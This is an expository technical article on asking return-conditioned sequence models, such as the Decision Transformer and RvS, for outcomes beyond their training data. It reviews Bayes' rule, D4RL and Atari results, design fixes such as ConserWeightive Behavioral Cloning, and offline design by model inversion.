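# Conditioning sequence models on outcomes more extreme than any in their training data

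## What it means to ask a model for a result it has never seen

A sequence model, today almost always a neural network, learns from many recorded sequences to predict the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. In the language models behind chatbots, the elements are words or pieces of words, but they can also be the moves and scores of a game, or a robot's sensor readings and motor commands. A trained model assigns a probability to every possible next element, and a user generates new sequences by drawing from those probabilities one element at a time.

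A user who wants a particular kind of sequence often fixes part of it in advance, such as the first line of a letter or the final score of a game, and has the model fill in the rest. This is called conditioning. Conditioning on an outcome is useful because most records of behaviour, human or machine, are mediocre. A model that imitates all of its records will be mediocre too, but if the records include outcomes, the user can ask for the behaviour that goes with the better ones.

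A user can also ask a trained model for an outcome better than any in the records, such as a score that no recorded player reached or a proof stronger than any in print. The model will still produce a sequence, but researchers disagree about what that sequence will be and whether the training data determine it.

### Return-to-go and the Decision Transformer

The procedure is easiest to follow in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting for rewards. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the screen of a video game, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. One complete run is an episode, the sum of its rewards is the return, and a rule for choosing actions is a policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot collect more. The mixture of agents that produced those episodes,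 good or bad, is called the behaviour policy.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned offline reinforcement learning into next-element prediction, using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The method first labels each moment of every recorded episode with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that moment to the end. If an episode of three moves earned 0, 5 and 3 points, the labels are 8, 8 and 3. The label leaves out past rewards because the model will later have to choose actions by the reward they should still bring in. Each episode then becomes one sequence in which return-to-go, state and action alternate.

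During training, the network reads a stretch of such a sequence (30 or 50 moments in the Atari video games) and learns to predict the action at each moment from everything up to and including the current state. The training objective measures only how closely the prediction matches the recorded action. Unlike standard methods, this one neither estimates how valuable each state or action is nor searches for the action with the highest value.

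At test time the return-to-go is unknown because the episode has not happened yet, so the user supplies a target return in its place, along with the starting state. The model produces an action, the game returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. For example, an agent with a target of 8 that earns 2 points on its first move has a target of 6 for its second. This repeats until the episode ends.

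Conditioning on a return can work very well when that return is within the range of the training data. In one test by Chen and colleagues, an agent passes through three rooms and gets a reward at the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. They trained on 10,000 episodes of random actions, which reach the reward about 3% of the time. Imitating all the episodes succeeded in 1.6% of attempts, while the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6%. Imitating only the successful episodes did just as well, at 95.1%, so in this case conditioning amounts to a kind of selection. If the requested return were higher than any in the training data, there would be no episodes to select.

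*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the core idea of giving the agent its desired reward as a command. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) presented a working algorithm based on it. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) presented a closely related method at the same time.

The earliest work on conditioning models on outcomes already included requests for results beyond the data. Schmidhuber suggested asking for twice the highest cumulative reward ever achieved. Srivastava and colleagues drew their targets from the range between the average return of the best episodes so far and one standard deviation above it. Chen and colleagues set the target for two of their four Atari games at about five times the highest return in the dataset.

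*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes the Decision Transformer as essentially a single iteration of the upside-down method. The original 2019 method runs in a loop. The agent tries for its target, the program labels the new episode with the return the agent earned, and training continues with that episode included. If the agent falls short of the target, the episode becomes an accurate example of how to earn a lower return. An offline model gets no such correction and has to respond to a request for an unseen return using the old records alone.

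### Bayes' rule and the empty record

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the training described above has a known end point. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write it out with Bayes' rule. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a return $R$, with $\beta$ as the behaviour policy,

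$$p(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{p(R \mid s, a)}{p(R \mid s)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so the conditioned policy is proportional to $p(R \mid s, a)$ times the behaviour policy. It takes how often the recorded agents chose each action in that state and weights it by how often the return $R$ followed. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same rule for returns on a continuous scale, with probability densities in place of probabilities. The term $p(R \mid s, a)$ depends on how the recorded agents usually acted after taking the action, so it doesn't measure what an expert could have achieved from the same state.

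When there are finitely many possible states and actions, Srivastava and colleagues estimate the conditioned policy by counting. Suppose a game's recorded scores run from 0 to 100, and 1,000 recorded games pass through a certain fork, where the player turned left in 800 games and right in 200. Eight of the left-turn games and 32 of the right-turn games ended with exactly 90 points. When the requested score is 90, the estimated probability of turning right is therefore 32/40, or 80%, although players turned right in only 20% of the games.

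For a request of 150 points, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined, because no game in the records ended with that score. The records therefore give no reason to favour left or right, or to assign an even chance to each.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that with limited experience or continuous states, there will often be no recorded match for a given state and command, so they train a network instead of looking answers up. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball several times and observed how fast it went should be able to work out that a higher speed requires a harder hit. A gap inside the recorded range has neighbours on both sides. If the records contain scores of 88 and 92 but none of 90, almost any sensible rule for filling the gap gives much the same result. But if the highest recorded score is 100, a score of 150 has neighbours only below it, and the nearest is 50 points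 away.

The zero can arise in three ways. The recorded players might reach 150 once in a million games, with the sample too small to include such a game. In that case $p(a \mid s, 150)$ has a definite value, but it can't be learned from the data. Or these players might never reach 150 however long they played, though a better player could. Or the game may not allow 150 at all. In the last two cases the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero in truth as well as in the sample, so $p(a \mid s, 150)$ is undefined for this behaviour policy, even with unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove guarantees only for target returns that have positive probability under the behaviour policy, which excludes both of these cases. A once-in-a-million score still qualifies, but their bound on the loss from limited data grows in inverse proportion to that probability, so it guarantees very little unless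 the dataset is enormous.

Getting an answer anyway requires an assumption, and that assumption can determine the answer entirely. Suppose that players at another fork go left and right equally often, and that scores follow a bell curve with mean 60 and standard deviation 10 after a left turn, and one with mean 50 and standard deviation 15 after a right turn. A request for 70 then favours left by about two to one, while a request for 150 favours right by more than fifty million to one, because the wider curve falls off much more slowly. But suppose instead that the game cannot award more than 100 points, and that a 150 appears only when the scoreboard misreads, equally often after either turn. Then a request for 150 carries no information about which way to go, and the conditioned policy is the same as the behaviour policy. A few hundred recorded games would hardly be enough to distinguish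 between these two assumptions.

A neural network makes such an assumption implicitly, through its design and training. It outputs an action for any target it is given, so it never stops with an error at 0/0. In the Decision Transformer, a learned linear layer turns the return-to-go into a list of numbers, which are then normalised (in the Atari version, by a function that squeezes each number to between −1 and 1). As a result, targets far enough above the training range all become nearly indistinguishable to the rest of the network. Kumar and colleagues instead multiply an encoding of the target into every intermediate layer so that the network cannot ignore it. Two such networks could predict the recorded actions equally well and still produce different actions for a target of 150.

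Subtracting rewards from the target as the agent earns them can also produce conditions absent from the training data. An agent that starts with a target of 150 and matches the best recorded score of 100 will finish with 50 points still to earn and no moves left. A return-to-go of 50 is ordinary earlier in a game, but no recorded game ends with it. Penalties can cause a similar problem because subtracting a negative reward raises the target. Srivastava and colleagues encountered this problem in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and capped the target during evaluation at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

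### Numbers and descriptions

A general language model has no input reserved for a target return, so the user has to describe the desired outcome in the prompt, the text that the model continues. For example, the prompt might introduce "a proof that surpasses all earlier work".

A prompt controls only the text that the model continues. A user can write that the proof below surpasses all earlier work, but no opening text can guarantee that it does. The user could generate thousands of proofs and keep those that qualify, but this is hopeless if the model almost never produces one. Later sections call the user's prompt an observation conditional, meaning a condition on what is recorded rather than what is true. The return labels in a game dataset are also records, but they usually match the true returns because, in an ordinary simulator, the program that runs the game also computes the score.

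Sentences announcing an unprecedented proof may be quite common in the training data, since press releases, novels and letters from cranks contain plenty of them. Accounts of past breakthroughs also fit the description, because those results were unprecedented at the time. But the data cannot contain a proof that surpasses everything in the data, so none of the text the model has seen following such an announcement is an example of what the user means.

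Words also carry more information than a number does. To a control policy, 150 is a position on a scale, and the network interprets it based on how recorded actions varied along that scale. A description in English is associated with who writes such things, when and why, so a language model has far more material from which to infer how the described outcome might have come about. But it usually gets less feedback. Chen and colleagues observe that work on controlled text generation mostly holds the condition constant, whereas a return-to-go changes with every reward. The sentence about the unsurpassed proof stays the same in the prompt even if the proof is going badly.

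A game record given to a language model as text, with "final score: 150" at the top, is a mixed case, because the score is both a point on a scale and a statement that somebody might have had reasons to write.

### A request for 150 points

Suppose a model has learned from game records with scores between 0 and 100, and a user asks it for a game that scores 150. There are three competing answers about what the model will produce.

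One view is that the training data do not determine how a model behaves when asked for a result it has never seen. It may act well, badly or at random without contradicting anything it learned. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls a target far above the observed returns "an extrapolation request" that the training objective does not constrain.

Another possibility is that the model extends a trend. If play gets faster and more accurate as scores rise from 20 to 100, the model would continue in that direction when asked for a higher score, and play better than anyone in the records. Chen and colleagues believe their model sometimes did this in the Atari game Seaquest.

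The model may also infer what would most probably have caused a record of 150 and behave accordingly. The cause could be a lucky streak, a doctored scoreboard, or a player who was not human. The literature review in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes lucky streaks as a known hazard of conditioning on very high returns.

Underdetermination is a claim about the data, while the trend and the inferred cause are claims about what trained models do outside the range of the data. Either of those could be true of a particular model even if the data permit both. Their predictions differ most clearly as the target rises. If the model follows a trend, a request for 500 should produce play at least as strong as a request for 150, up to whatever limit the game or the network imposes. If it infers causes, each increase makes skill a less believable explanation, and at some point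 the most likely explanation for a score of 500 is an ordinary game with a broken counter.

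## The view that the training data leave the answer undetermined

The training objective does not constrain how a model responds to targets above the best recorded return. On this view, the network's design and the spread of returns in the training data determine the response, which is not based on any inference about what a score of 150 would involve.

If the training data leave the answer undetermined, a minor design change could be enough to make two networks respond in opposite ways to a very high target, even if they have learned the same records about equally well. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that minor changes can have this effect. If models did infer something from the target, such as that play should be better still or that the scoreboard must be broken, the two networks should make roughly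 the same inference.

### Two networks, the same records

They compared the Decision Transformer with RvS (short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning"), a method that Scott Emmons and colleagues published in 2021. RvS uses a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. A list of numbers goes in, a few layers of weighted sums transform it, and an action comes out. The network has no memory of earlier moments. Its input at each step is the current state and the average reward that the agent still has to earn per remaining step,

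$$\omega_t = \frac{g_t}{H - t + 1},$$

where $g_t$ is the return-to-go at step $t$ and $H$ is the maximum length of an episode. The Decision Transformer in this comparison read the last 20 steps, with return-to-go, state and action as separate elements.

The records came from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Three of its tasks reward simulated robots for moving forward: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah. Each task has several datasets, including "medium", which holds a million steps from a policy about a third as good as an expert. "Med-replay" holds all the steps recorded while a policy was learning to reach that level, including its early failures. "Med-expert" is half medium data and half expert data. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert gets 100.

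On walker2d, Nguyen and colleagues raised the target step by step and recorded the return each agent achieved. The achieved return followed the target up to about the observed maximum. Beyond that, the Decision Transformer's return stayed level on all three datasets. So did RvS's return on medium and med-expert, but it dropped quickly on med-replay. They report similar findings in the other environments.

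RvS was the same network in all three cases, so its collapse on med-replay must be at least partly due to the data. Nguyen and colleagues point to the distribution of returns. Most med-replay episodes have low returns, which leaves the network few high-return examples to learn from.

The form of the input may contribute too. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps, a target of 5,000 points and enough skill to earn 3 points per step. The RvS input, the average still required per step, starts at 5 points, rises to 23 after 900 steps and reaches 2,003 at the last step. The Decision Transformer's input, the return-to-go, shrinks from 5,000 to about 2,000. An RvS input that starts slightly beyond the training data can therefore end far beyond it. Nguyen and colleagues don't offer this as an explanation, but it follows from the formula.

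They also scored both methods on all nine datasets with the target fixed at an expert's return, and neither method was better on every dataset. On halfcheetah-med-replay, RvS scored −0.4, no better than random play, against 34.5 for the Decision Transformer. On hopper-med-replay, RvS scored 87.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.4. The averages were close, at 64.6 and 66.7. How far an expert's return exceeds the data varies between datasets, and in the med-expert sets it is about equal to the highest returns, so the averages mix ordinary targets with extreme ones.

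### Whether the network can ignore its target

Nguyen and colleagues traced the Decision Transformer's steadiness to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine the elements of a sequence, called tokens. For each token, the network takes a weighted average of information from the others, computing new weights for every sequence. If the return token gets a weight near zero, the target has almost no influence on the action. A Decision Transformer could therefore ignore an unusual return and still predict actions well from the states. RvS cannot ignore the target in this way, because the target enters the same weighted sums as the state.

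To test this, they built a version of the Decision Transformer that merges each step's state and return-to-go into one token, so attention can't skip the return without also losing the state. Averaged over ten training runs, the merged network's performance depended strongly on the target and fell quickly once the target was beyond the returns in the data, much as RvS's had.

This is the paper's best evidence that the training data leave the answer undetermined. The merged network had the same information as the original, learned from the same episodes and minimised the same error. If the original had learned what a very high return implies, it's hard to see why the arrangement of the input should matter. It's also hard to argue that the merged network hadn't learned what returns mean, since it responded to targets within the data. The test is less conclusive about attention, because merging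 also shortens the sequence and mixes the return into the network's representation of every state, and either change could have its own effects.

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a Decision Transformer on recordings of a simulated four-legged ant and averaged the weights in its first attention layer over whole episodes. Most of the weight went to states and very little to returns. They also tracked the return-to-go as the agent collected rewards. It would end at zero if the agent hit its target exactly, but for every target they tried, it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero. The agent therefore kept earning rewards at about the same rate long after it had reached the requested total.

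Those targets were all within the range of the data, so the ant's network gave little weight even to ordinary returns. This complicates Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that attention can ignore a return when it is unusual. A flat curve beyond the observed maximum can therefore come from a network that ignores only unusual targets, or from one whose output depends little on any target.

These networks were small (RvS had two hidden layers and the locomotion Decision Transformer had three), and each learned a single task from scratch. Their training data contained nothing about sport, fraud or broken scoreboards, so the fact that a walking robot's controller makes no inference is weak evidence that a language model makes none.

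### What a level curve shows

If an agent's return stays the same while its target rises, the target has usually stopped affecting the network's output. This may be better than a collapse in return, and Nguyen and colleagues treat it as the realistic goal, which they call "reliable" conditioning. But if a person asks for 150 points and consistently gets 60, nothing in the output indicates that the request was out of range.

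A network that ignores its target has to choose actions from the rest of its input, so it imitates the recorded behavior that fits the recent states and actions in its window. The return at which its performance levels off depends on how good that imitation is. With an expert's return as the target, the Decision Transformer scored 53.4 on walker2d-med-replay and 34.5 on halfcheetah-med-replay, on a scale where the expert scores 100. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with a score of 56.4 ± 20.1 on hopper-med-replay.

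The recent history can be as unfamiliar to the model as the target. In training, the model's window contains what recorded agents did, but at test time it fills up with the model's own actions. Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, tracked this drift on a simulated maze task. They trained a separate network to predict the next state from the model's window and action, then froze it and measured its errors while a Decision Transformer ran. The errors rose above the range found on held-out recordings and stayed there for long stretches, which became more common as the episode went on. Once the history has drifted this far, they write, the action is "poorly constrained by the training objective". The argument that the training data leave the answer undetermined therefore applies to unfamiliar histories too, even when the target is not extreme.

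Gautam and colleagues vary how much history is used to choose each action. At each step, their program considers windows of the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps and rejects any whose recent prediction error exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on held-out data. A critic, a network that estimates an action's return, then picks among the actions generated from the remaining windows. On the medium maze, this method scored 66.1, compared with 8.2 in published results for the plain Decision Transformer. Part of the gain came from the critic, which also influences training. But when they kept the same critic and removed only the rejection rule, the score fell and the longest run of high errors was about eight times as long.

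So a level curve is weak evidence of competence and even weaker evidence of safety, which none of these experiments measured. A controller that ignores every target above 100 could still fall over, and it could also ignore a request to go slowly.

### ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning

If the training data don't determine how a network responds to high targets, a designer can add examples that do. Nguyen and colleagues did this with ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning. (Behavioral cloning means learning to imitate recorded actions.) The method changes how often the network trains on each episode and also trains it on artificially high targets.

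The first of these changes gives more weight to good episodes. The program sorts episodes by return into 20 bins and draws from bin $b$ with probability

$$P(b) \propto \frac{f(b)}{f(b)+\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar r_b - \hat r^\star|}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $f(b)$ is the share of episodes in the bin, $\bar r_b$ their average return and $\hat r^\star$ the observed maximum. The exponential favours bins near the top. They set $\kappa$ to the distance between the observed maximum and the 90th percentile, so a bin that far below the maximum has its weight cut to 37%. The fraction in front stops a handful of lucky or odd episodes from dominating. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a bin with 10% of the episodes keeps 91% of its weight, while a bin with 0.1% keeps only 9%.

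For RvS they also added a penalty, which they call a conservative regulariser. It takes the episodes with returns above the 95th percentile and adds the same positive random amount $\varepsilon$ to the return-to-go at every step. The amount is always large enough to bring the episode's total up to the observed maximum or higher. In the robot tasks it could reach about 3,460 points beyond. The network must then predict the original actions despite the inflated target:

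$$\mathcal{C}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\mathbb{1}[r_\tau > \hat r_{95}]\;\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t}\bigl(a_t - \pi_\theta(s_t, \omega_t^{\varepsilon})\bigr)^2\right], \qquad \omega_t^{\varepsilon} = \frac{g_t + \varepsilon}{H - t + 1}.$$

Here $r_\tau$ is the true return of episode $\tau$, $|\tau|$ its length, $a_t$ the recorded action and $\pi_\theta$ the network's prediction. In effect, the penalty trains RvS to imitate the actions in the best 5% of recorded episodes whenever the requested return is impossible.

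With an expert's return as the target, the full method raised the average score of RvS over the nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5. The Decision Transformer improved from 66.7 to 71.9, with some of the largest gains on the low-quality med-replay sets. For RvS, Nguyen and colleagues also tested the two components separately:

| Dataset | RvS | Weighting only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
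| halfcheetah-med-replay | −0.4 | −0.8 | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| walker2d-med-replay | 54.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| hopper-med-replay | 87.7 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 87.7 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 61.7 | 73.1 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the noise. Weighting alone left RvS at −0.8 on halfcheetah-med-replay and slightly lowered the overall average, because performance still fell sharply past the observed maximum. More good examples below the maximum didn't determine what the network would do above it. On AntMaze, however, a set of maze tasks where the return is either 0 or 1, the weighting raised the success rate by about 60%. The noise made little difference there, as expected when no sensible target exceeds the data.

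When Nguyen and colleagues added the same noise to the top half of the episodes, or to all of them, results on walker2d-med-replay were poor because the network learned to respond to extreme targets with the actions of mediocre episodes. A percentile that the experimenters chose therefore determined whether very high targets led to competent or bad walking. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the recorded data had already determined what those targets meant.

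Tuning had partly hidden the problem in earlier publications. Emmons and colleagues reported higher RvS scores than these because they had tuned the target for each environment. People usually do this by running the trained policy with various targets and keeping the one that works best, but offline reinforcement learning is meant for situations where such trials are costly or dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues found no single rule that would replace these trials. RvS did best with a target of 0.8 times the observed maximum on walker2d-medium and 1.0 times on the other two walker2d datasets, so even capping the target at the observed maximum wasn't always best.

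Nguyen and colleagues went much further beyond the data in their Atari experiments, conditioning on five times the maximum observed return in Qbert and Seaquest. Plain RvS scored −0.4 and 0.2 on a normalised scale, close to random play. With weighting and noise it scored 19.1 and 1.4, and they note that these returns are much higher than the best in the dataset. They conclude that the penalty keeps the policy near the recorded actions without ruling out extrapolation. Conditioning on returns for which the data leave the answer undetermined can evidently produce very good results as well as very bad ones.

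### The gap between target and return since 2022

Later work has found that many of these models also miss targets well within the range of their training data. Tanaka and colleagues chose seven evenly spaced targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns, and measured the average distance between target and result on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. The Decision Transformer's error averaged 19.5 over twelve robot datasets. On Qbert it was 184, so the average miss was larger than the whole range of targets.

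Their own design, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, strengthens the return's influence on the model's output. It separates returns from states and actions, then adds an attention layer that attends only to returns. Another component uses the current return to rescale and shift the numbers representing each state and action. Kumar and colleagues had multiplied the target into their network's layers for much the same reason in 2019. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer reduced the average error to 10.8 on the robot datasets and to 41 on Qbert.

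The spread of returns mattered here as well. Across the four robots, the Decision Transformer's average error was 12.7 on med-replay, 17.3 on med-expert and 28.5 on medium. The redesigned network had lower errors on all three, but in the same order, and on halfcheetah-medium it hardly improved (36.3 against 36.9). This is partly an effect of scale, since the same miss counts for more when the range of targets is narrow. But a single policy produced each medium dataset, so the data probably contain little variation from which a network could learn what the return means. This suggests another explanation for the 2022 result. RvS may have stayed level on walker2d-medium because it had learned to ignore the target there, and collapsed on med-replay because it had learned from the wider spread of returns to respond to the target.

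In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) varied the target over D4RL's whole range of returns in steps of 100 points. They compared six methods, including their own, Q-Align DT. Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with a convolution, which combines neighbouring steps in a fixed pattern. QT and QCS use a critic to push the policy towards actions with high estimated value. The figures are root-mean-square errors on D4RL's normalised scale, so lower is better.

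| Method | Mean of nine datasets | halfcheetah-medium | halfcheetah-med-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.39 | 29.22 | 30.93 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 17.86 | 28.89 | 28.67 |
| Return-Aligned DT | 18.58 | 25.23 | 50.15 |
| QT | 34.22 | 28.07 | 28.25 |
| QCS | 32.81 | 28.88 | 28.12 |
| Q-Align DT | 9.01 | 12.36 | 17.80 |

If targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that always scores 50 has an error of 28.9, the lowest possible for a constant score. Four of the six methods have errors of 28 to 31 on both halfcheetah datasets, about what they would get by ignoring the target. Yang and Zhang also report that the existing models show almost no sensitivity to the target on this robot.

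The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer's average error of 50.15 is far worse than ignoring the target would produce. It occurs on the same dataset where RvS scored −0.4 when given an expert's return as its target. Tanaka and colleagues never tested their network beyond the data, and the average error doesn't show which targets it missed. But a network that has to respond to its target, and whose performance collapses when the target is too high, would produce an error of about this size. If that is the explanation, the merged-token result of 2022 has recurred in a design meant to improve control.

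Q-Align DT cuts the mean error to 9.01 by penalizing the network when a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value. During training, the program shifts the target by a random amount and compares the network's actions before and after. When given high targets, the method scored an average of 95 over the nine datasets, compared with 76 for the Decision Transformer. On halfcheetah-medium it scored 65.3, compared with 42.6.

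Other recent changes to the architecture have had large effects without any critic. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that successive returns-to-go differ only by the reward just earned. In standard problems, past rewards add nothing that the states and actions don't already contain, so only the latest return-to-go should matter. They removed the returns from the sequence and used only the latest one to rescale and shift the network's final representation before it predicts an action. On hopper-medium this raised the score from 68.3 to 99.4. Merely hiding the older returns from attention gave 69.1, so the gain came mainly from how the return entered the network. Adding a second layer to the component that reads the return lowered the score to 90.3. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the target, so their results can't show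 where any of these versions would break down, but they do show how much performance depends on design details that the training data don't determine.

### Supplying an answer for high targets

Yang and Zhang give perhaps the clearest formal statement of the undetermined view. Suppose the target $R^\star$ is above every return in the data. The usual training error averages over recorded actions that led to the requested return. No recorded action led to $R^\star$, so this part of the objective disappears. Their ordering penalty remains, and it is smallest when the network picks the recorded action with the highest estimated value. Their method should therefore respond to an enormous target by picking that action. A plain Decision Transformer has no ordering penalty, so its objective has no term left to minimise at $R^\star$.

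The proof assumes that the data include every possible action in every state, which no robot dataset does, and the result depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates. Even so, it describes a definite response to extreme targets that comes from the training objective. An idealised form of QT produces the same response by a different method. The penalty of Nguyen and colleagues instead leads to imitation of the best recorded episodes, although all three methods can start from the same data.

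Yang and Zhang also restate a guarantee from Brandfonbrener and colleagues that indicates how support runs out before the observed maximum. With unlimited data, the achieved return falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the behaviour policy earns the requested return, $H$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ limits how often chance changes a reward or the next state. Take a game of ten steps with at most one point per step and $\epsilon = 0.001$. If one recorded episode in ten reaches the target, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points. If one in 10,000 does, the limit is about 1,000 points, in a game where nobody can score more than ten. The guarantee has become worthless although the target still occurs in the data.

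Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, accept this limit and avoid extreme targets. In the standard theory, the initial target must be one that the behaviour policy can earn, and later targets can change only by subtracting rewards. They argue that a policy under those rules can do no better than the best episode in the data. Instead of subtracting rewards, their program sets the target at every step to the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode achieved from the current state.

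Liu and colleagues describe an agent that can beat its best recorded example even though every target it receives has a precedent in the records. They illustrate this with a three-step game and three recorded episodes, which earned 80, 81 and 75 points. A conventional agent is given a target of 81 and repeats the second episode. Their agent finds the best recorded continuation at each step, switches episodes when another offers more, and finishes with more than 81 points. Joining good parts of different episodes is called stitching. Liu and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, their policy is at least as good as any that follows the conventional rules.

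## The view that models can extend a trend past their best example

Liu and colleagues avoid targets without a precedent. On the trend view, such a target can itself improve the result.

In some games, extending the trend would be the correct thing to do. Suppose a game consists of 100 separate choices and pays one point for each good one, and the recorded players choose well 60% of the time. In 1,000 such games the best score will probably be about 76. In the games that ended with 70 points, 70 of the 100 choices were good, so a model that imitates those games should choose well 70% of the time. The same reasoning works for any score $R$:

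$$p(\text{good choice} \mid R) = \frac{R}{100}.$$

The records cover this line only for scores from the 40s to the 70s. A network that learned the line and continued it to 100 would make every choice well and beat the best recorded game by about 24 points. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because these players could score 100, though only about once in $10^{22}$ games.

A network whose line bends downwards after 76 would fit the records equally well, so the data still don't determine the answer. But continuing the line is a reasonable guess if good choices explain high scores throughout the range. The line has to end at perfect play, since a score of 150 points would require good choices 150% of the time.

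All of the improvement in this game comes from making good choices more consistently, since the recorded players had already made every kind of good choice. Following a trend can also lead to actions that aren't in the data. In Srivastava and colleagues' example, an agent learns that a faster ball requires a harder hit, so it might hit harder than it ever has. This is riskier because there is no record of what happens at that force.

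### Seaquest and the shortest path

Chen and colleagues tested how closely the Decision Transformer's results follow its targets by varying the target return over a wide range. Target and achieved return were highly correlated on every task. On the Atari game Seaquest, they could also prompt the model with returns above the highest in the dataset, and they conclude that it is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". They plot the result but don't say in the text how far the model exceeded the best game in the dataset.

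The Decision Transformer played Seaquest poorly when given a target of about five times the highest return in the data. It scored 2.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. Plain imitation, which had no target, scored 2.1. Any trend the model extended began near the bottom of the scale, where there is plenty of room to improve, so the result is poor evidence about requests to exceed the best human play.

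The result could be a coincidence. A network still produces some response when the target is outside the training range, and across several games that response may happen to improve play in one of them. The network may also have treated five times the maximum much like the highest targets it was trained on, because its input layer makes very high targets nearly indistinguishable. The result would be more persuasive if the model played differently for targets above the observed maximum, in a way that made sense for a higher score.

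Later work has done little to settle the matter. Yan (2024), in *Decision Transformer vs. Decision Mamba*, compared the Decision Transformer with a variant that replaces attention on twelve Atari games, setting the target return in each game to five times the highest in the data. In Seaquest, the target was 1,570 and the best recorded return was 314. Yan calls it a naive assumption that an optimistic target helps, and leaves the target's effect as an open question. Yan used the same multiple throughout, so the comparison can't show whether a lower target would have done as well.

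Nguyen and colleagues' modified RvS also scored higher than the best Seaquest game in its training data, but it had trained on inflated targets, so the gain may have come from better imitation. In *Generative Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, the abstract of a 2023 conference talk, Grover cites that work when he calls the Decision Transformer reliable at generalising to returns outside the data. In the robot experiments, reliability meant that the return stayed level rather than rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still warns that too high a target may take the model outside its data.

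Chen and colleagues also trained a model to find the shortest path between two points in a network. The training data contained only random walks, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, so a higher return meant a shorter path. The model produced paths close to the shortest possible. Of these, 15.8% were new combinations of recorded segments, and the rest already appeared within a recorded walk.

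This result is evidence for selection and recombination, because it doesn't depend on a condition beyond the data. The model predicted returns as well as actions, and the program weighted the predicted returns in favour of short paths. The target was therefore a return to which the model already assigned some probability from that point.

### Designs that score above every known one

The purpose of offline design, also called offline model-based optimisation, is to find a design that scores higher than any in the existing data. An engineer has a file of past designs, such as molecules or robot bodies, each with a measured score. New measurements are expensive, so the program has to propose new designs from this file alone.

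One way to look for a design that scores higher than any in the training data is to train a model to generate designs from scores, then give it a score above the best in the data. The more obvious method is to train a network to predict a design's score and adjust a design until the prediction is as high as possible, but this tends to fail because it finds designs whose scores the network greatly overestimates.

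Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, built such a model. Its inputs are a score $y$ and a list of random numbers $z$, which allows it to produce many designs for the same score. To decide how high a score to request, they also trained a separate network $f_\theta$ that predicts scores from designs. Writing $f_\theta^{-1}(y,z)$ for the design that the first model produces, their program solves

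$$\max_{y,\,z}\; f_\theta\bigl(f_\theta^{-1}(y,z)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bigl|\,y - f_\theta\bigl(f_\theta^{-1}(y,z)\bigr)\bigr| \le \epsilon_1, \quad \log p_0(z) > \epsilon_2 .$$

The first constraint requires the requested and predicted scores to differ by at most $\epsilon_1$. The second requires $z$ to be likely under its training distribution $p_0$. The requested score can therefore exceed the best recorded score, but only while the two networks remain consistent with each other.

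In their clearest test of extrapolation, Kumar and Levine trained the model on photographs of faces with known ages and searched for the youngest face it could produce. They trained one version only on faces older than 15 and another only on faces older than 25. Thirteen people then compared pairs of the images, and Kumar and Levine estimated the faces' apparent ages from their answers. The first version's faces averaged 13.6 years, and the youngest was 12.2. The second version's faces averaged 26.2, older than the youngest faces in its training data, although its youngest was 23.9. The search also selected which ages to request from the model, and the published results don't list them.

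The younger set is a modest success, but the training labels were actual ages, while the results were judges' impressions of age. These judges might also guess that a real 15-year-old was 13. Another experiment sought handwritten digits with the thickest possible strokes. Without the search, requesting the highest score in the data sometimes produced images that weren't valid digits. Even a request at the observed maximum can fail when few examples lie near it.

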